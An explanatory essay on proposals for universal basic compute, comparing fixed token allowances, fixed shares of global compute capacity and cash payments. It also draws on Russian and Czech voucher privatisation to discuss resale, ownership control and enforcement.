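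The AI Corner quotes Altman as saying that the price of a given level of intelligence falls about tenfold a year. At that rate, a yearly allowance of a billion Fable-level tokens would be worth $40,000 now, $4,000 in a year and $40 in three years. The tokens would still be just as useful, so someone who uses them to run a small business might not mind. But someone who sells them to pay the rent would lose almost all of that income.

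A fixed allowance of tokens would be poor protection against losing a job to AI. Employers are most likely to replace workers when AI is cheap, which is also when the tokens are worth least.

A fixed fraction of the world's capacity holds its value better. If a share s of all tokens goes to N people, and the world's tokens would sell for R dollars a year, each person's part is worth

s × R / N

Prices can then fall by 90% without making anyone poorer, as long as the world produces ten times as many tokens. With Altman's figures of 40% and 8 billion people, and an invented R of $2 trillion, each person would get $100 a year.

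### Three people and three allowances

Suppose a million tokens cost $1 this year, and a government is choosing between three yearly allowances that are worth the same now: a billion tokens, a fixed share of total capacity equal to a billion tokens this year, or $1,000 in cash. Next year, capacity may quadruple and the price of a million tokens fall to $0.10. Or capacity may double while demand grows faster, raising the price to $3.

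| Next year's allowance | If compute becomes cheap | If compute becomes scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 1 billion tokens, worth $100 | 1 billion tokens, worth $3,000 |
| Fixed fraction | 4 billion tokens, worth $400 | 2 billion tokens, worth $6,000 |
| Cash | $1,000, enough for 10 billion tokens | $1,000, enough for 0.33 billion tokens |

A researcher needs as much compute as possible this year and next. A gardener never needs any. A student needs it only next year, and can save cash until then but not compute, because idle chip time can't be used later. The next table shows which allowance each would choose. Anyone given a different allowance would envy a person who received the one they would have chosen.

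| | Cheap, no resale | Scarce, no resale | Cheap, resale | Scarce, resale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Cash | Fraction | Cash | Fraction |
| Gardener | Cash | Cash | Cash | Fraction |
| Student | Cash | Fraction | Cash | Fraction |

If people can resell their compute, all three prefer the same option, because only the allowance's market value matters. Even the gardener wants the fraction when compute is scarce, since it sells for $6,000. If they can't resell it, the gardener gets nothing from either kind of compute and always envies people with cash. The student wastes the first year's tokens but still prefers the fraction if compute becomes scarce, because two years' cash would by then buy only 0.67 billion tokens, while the fraction provides 2 billion.

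Nobody chooses the fixed number of tokens, because the fraction of capacity provides more tokens whenever capacity grows. The fixed number would be better only if capacity shrank, for example after a war that destroyed chip factories.

An equal allowance is envy-free whichever kind the government picks, but a ban on resale makes it inefficient. The researcher would pay for the tokens that the gardener leaves unused, and both would gain.

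The fraction protects people better than cash in a shortage because the government fixed the cash payment at $1,000. If the government taxed compute sales and shared the revenue equally, the payments would rise and fall with the market, as the value of a sellable fraction does. The gardener would get money without having to find a buyer.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in July 2026, recommends something similar, a citizen's dividend pegged to compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says the dividend rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab* gives a starting figure of $45,000 in 2032 and says the money comes from fees for compute and robot permits. Such sums are possible only because the scenario assumes that AI makes the economy grow extraordinarily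 fast.

Giving people compute still has one advantage over paying them a dividend. When supply is fixed, cash grants raise the price of compute, as in the earlier example of ten citizens and a firm. An allowance guarantees a quantity, which matters to people who need the compute itself.

### How much control would people have?

Altman also wanted people to have a say in the future. Trammell and Ho's *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026) ranks the main proposals by how much control each gives people over capital, meaning the machines and companies that would earn most of the income if AI did most of the work.

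| Proposal | How people control the capital |
|---|---|
| Philanthropy | They don't, and depend on the owners' goodwill |
| Basic income | They vote for politicians, who can tax and regulate companies |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state votes the shares for them and collects dividends even if a company moves abroad |
| Universal basic capital | They vote their own shares and receive the dividends directly |
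| Universal basic capital with kill switches | They can also redirect, stop or even destroy particular machines |

The order isn't strict. Trammell and Ho point out that a democratic fund that uses its votes aggressively might give citizens more influence than they would have as millions of separate shareholders.

People who care about control usually worry that a basic income won't last. Workers can strike, and industrial economies needed educated people who lived close together and could organise. That may be partly why democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution. If robots did all the work, people living on a basic income would have no labour to withhold. A kill switch would let them stop the machines much as a strike stops a factory. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that this sounds cartoonish and dangerous, and use it to show what full control would involve.

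They also think the worry may be too fatalistic. Rich countries already support many people whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly. Wealthy taxpayers pay for a legal system that makes other wealthy people pay too, and this arrangement could continue without workers. But taxpayers support pensioners partly because most of them expect to become pensioners, whereas the owners of robots might never expect to need a basic income.

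Trammell and Ho don't rank universal basic compute. Someone with a token allowance could decide what a small part of the world's computing power does, which a shareholder can't. But the allowance would carry no vote on how the company providing it behaves, and the company could cut it off. A token allowance gives people less lasting control than shares with votes. Owning part of a data centre would give them more, if the ownership carried real rights.

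### Why not give people money and let them buy capital?

People with a basic income could buy shares, bonds or a family farm. They could also spend everything and trust that the next payment will arrive. The case for cash is that they know best which of these they need. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a government might still prefer an in-kind transfer, which here means giving people the capital itself:

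- **Behavioural bias.** People who are used to living on wages may save too little or invest badly. A permanent share of capacity would help, but tokens that expire each year wouldn't, because nobody can save them.
- **Externalities.** Concentrated ownership may harm everyone else, for instance if the richest people could use fleets of autonomous drones to gain political power. Someone who sells their shares for cash ignores this harm to others. Spreading tokens widely does little to prevent it if a few companies still own the machines.
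- **Economies of scale.** Some private companies accept only large investors, and a fund can vote millions of small holdings together. A government could also buy compute in bulk more cheaply than individuals can.

All three are better arguments for shares than for tokens, and so is the insurance argument. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) reports that Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood see universal basic capital as insurance against uncertainty about AI's future path. In the paper's own model, capital's share of income approaches 100% if AI eventually does every essential task, so someone who owned some of that capital would gain from the same change that ended their wages.

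The insurance works only if people hold the assets that become valuable. If competition between AI companies pushes prices down, most of the gains may go to customers, and neither shares in AI companies nor compute would pay much. A broad index fund would be safer because it would also include the companies that use AI.

### What happened when Russians could sell their vouchers

In 1992, Russia began giving nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. People could sell the vouchers for cash, and many did. Prices rose more than twentyfold that year and wiped out people's savings, so a little money now could easily seem better than shares in a factory that might never pay a dividend.

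Control of the companies was soon spread much less equally than the vouchers had been. Managers and workers could buy shares in their own firms on special terms, which gave insiders a majority in most firms. Bernard Black, Reinier Kraakman and Anna Tarassova had supported rapid privatisation, but in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000) they concluded that it leads to massive self-dealing by managers and controlling shareholders when a country has no good way to prevent such self-dealing. They also blamed the government for selling control of its largest companies cheaply to people who then looted them.

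Reselling vouchers was only part of the problem. In 1995, Russia sold stakes in several of its biggest oil and metals companies through a separate scheme, in which a few bankers lent the government money and ended up with the shares. A ban on selling vouchers wouldn't have prevented that.

Czech citizens kept more of their vouchers but gave up much of the control over them. In the first round of privatisation, they placed about 70% of their voucher points with investment funds, some of which had promised very high returns. Managers of some funds then stripped companies of their assets. But in *Ownership Concentration and Corporate Performance in the Czech Republic* (1999), Stijn Claessens and Simeon Djankov studied 706 Czech firms and found that those with more concentrated ownership were more profitable and productive.

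Universal basic capital is meant to spread ownership widely, but a company may run better with one large owner who watches the managers.

### Should people be able to sell their share for good?

The same dispute arose in July 2026 over the resources of space. The epilogue of *AI 2040: Plan A* imagines that superintelligent AI arrives in 2040 and people divide up those resources. Everyone gets a claim and can sell it, so people who were already rich could end up with far more galaxies than everyone else.

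Some readers wanted to make at least part of each claim inalienable, meaning the holder couldn't sell it, pledge it for a loan or lease it out for a thousand years. They pointed to Russia's vouchers as a warning. Similar legal bans already exist, such as those on selling organs or signing away a US Social Security pension.

Others doubted that the rich would buy up everything. One commenter on the announcement, *AI 2040 Plan A*, argued that there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority of holders. But a shortage of buyers' money also lowers the price, and desperate people may still sell. Hardly anyone in the scenario would be desperate, though, since they would be receiving an enormous dividend. This is probably the biggest difference from Russia in 1992, and it suggests that a sellable share is much safer for people who also have a reliable cash income.

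The post *On Owning Galaxies* rejects the premise of the dispute because it doubts that today's property rights would survive superintelligence.

The usual objection to a ban on sale is that it blocks trades both sides want. Suppose a compute allowance is worth $1,000 a year forever. At 5% interest, the right to receive it is worth about $20,000. Someone who needs $8,000 for an operation might want to sell half of that right for $10,000, and a ban would stop them. But a ban would also protect someone behind on the rent who might otherwise sell the whole right for $3,000 and regret it for decades.

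A reasonable compromise is to let people sell this year's compute but not their right to future years. If they make a bad deal, they lose at most one year's allowance, and the researcher can still buy what the gardener doesn't use. The person who needs an operation could borrow from a public lender, which would recover the money from a limited number of future allowances. Trammell and Ho mention a similar limit for basic income, where people couldn't borrow freely against future payments.

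This compromise protects people's income better than it spreads control. A large company could still buy most of the allowances every year and use them itself, although it would have to keep paying for them. Stopping that would require a ban on all resale, which would be hard to enforce because a buyer could pay people to submit requests from their own accounts.

### Who would own and enforce the allowance?

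Compute is easier to police than most goods. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats an argument from 2024 that regulators can detect compute, measure it and exclude people from it, and that only a handful of companies make the necessary chips. An operator could therefore count each person's tokens accurately, but it could cut people off just as easily.

If an AI company owned the machines and ran the scheme, it would decide which model people got and how to count their use. Weeks compares this to being a customer instead of a citizen, because voters can change a public benefit but can't vote out a company. She also points out that people can't pay rent with compute. Reselling it would help only if people could get a decent price, and if the company running the scheme were also the main buyer, it could keep the price low.

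A government could own the machines instead. EuroHPC already offers publicly owned capacity for training AI. But according to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, public projects in Europe and the United States are still far from letting users govern the machines. Voters would have some influence over a national allowance, but a government that ran the data centres could withhold compute from its critics.

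A tax would avoid the need for public data centres. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes taxing the use of AI models at the point of sale, and argues that governments could enforce the tax with existing ways of monitoring compute. The revenue could fund cash payments. A government could also collect the tax in tokens, for example 8 of every 20 in Altman's scheme, and distribute them. Collecting money would be simpler, and would let people buy tokens from whichever company they trusted.

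Any scheme that gives everyone an equal allowance also has to stop people from claiming twice. Altman's Worldcoin project tried to do this by scanning people's irises. By May 2024, Spain, France and Portugal had temporarily banned the project and Kenya had told it to stop, according to TechSpot. A government could use its tax or pension records, but no such records cover the whole world.

A worldwide allowance would also depend on the few countries that host most data centres. In June 2026, the US government barred foreigners from two Anthropic models. A teacher in Nairobi with an allowance on those models would have lost it, whereas with cash she could have bought access to another company's model.
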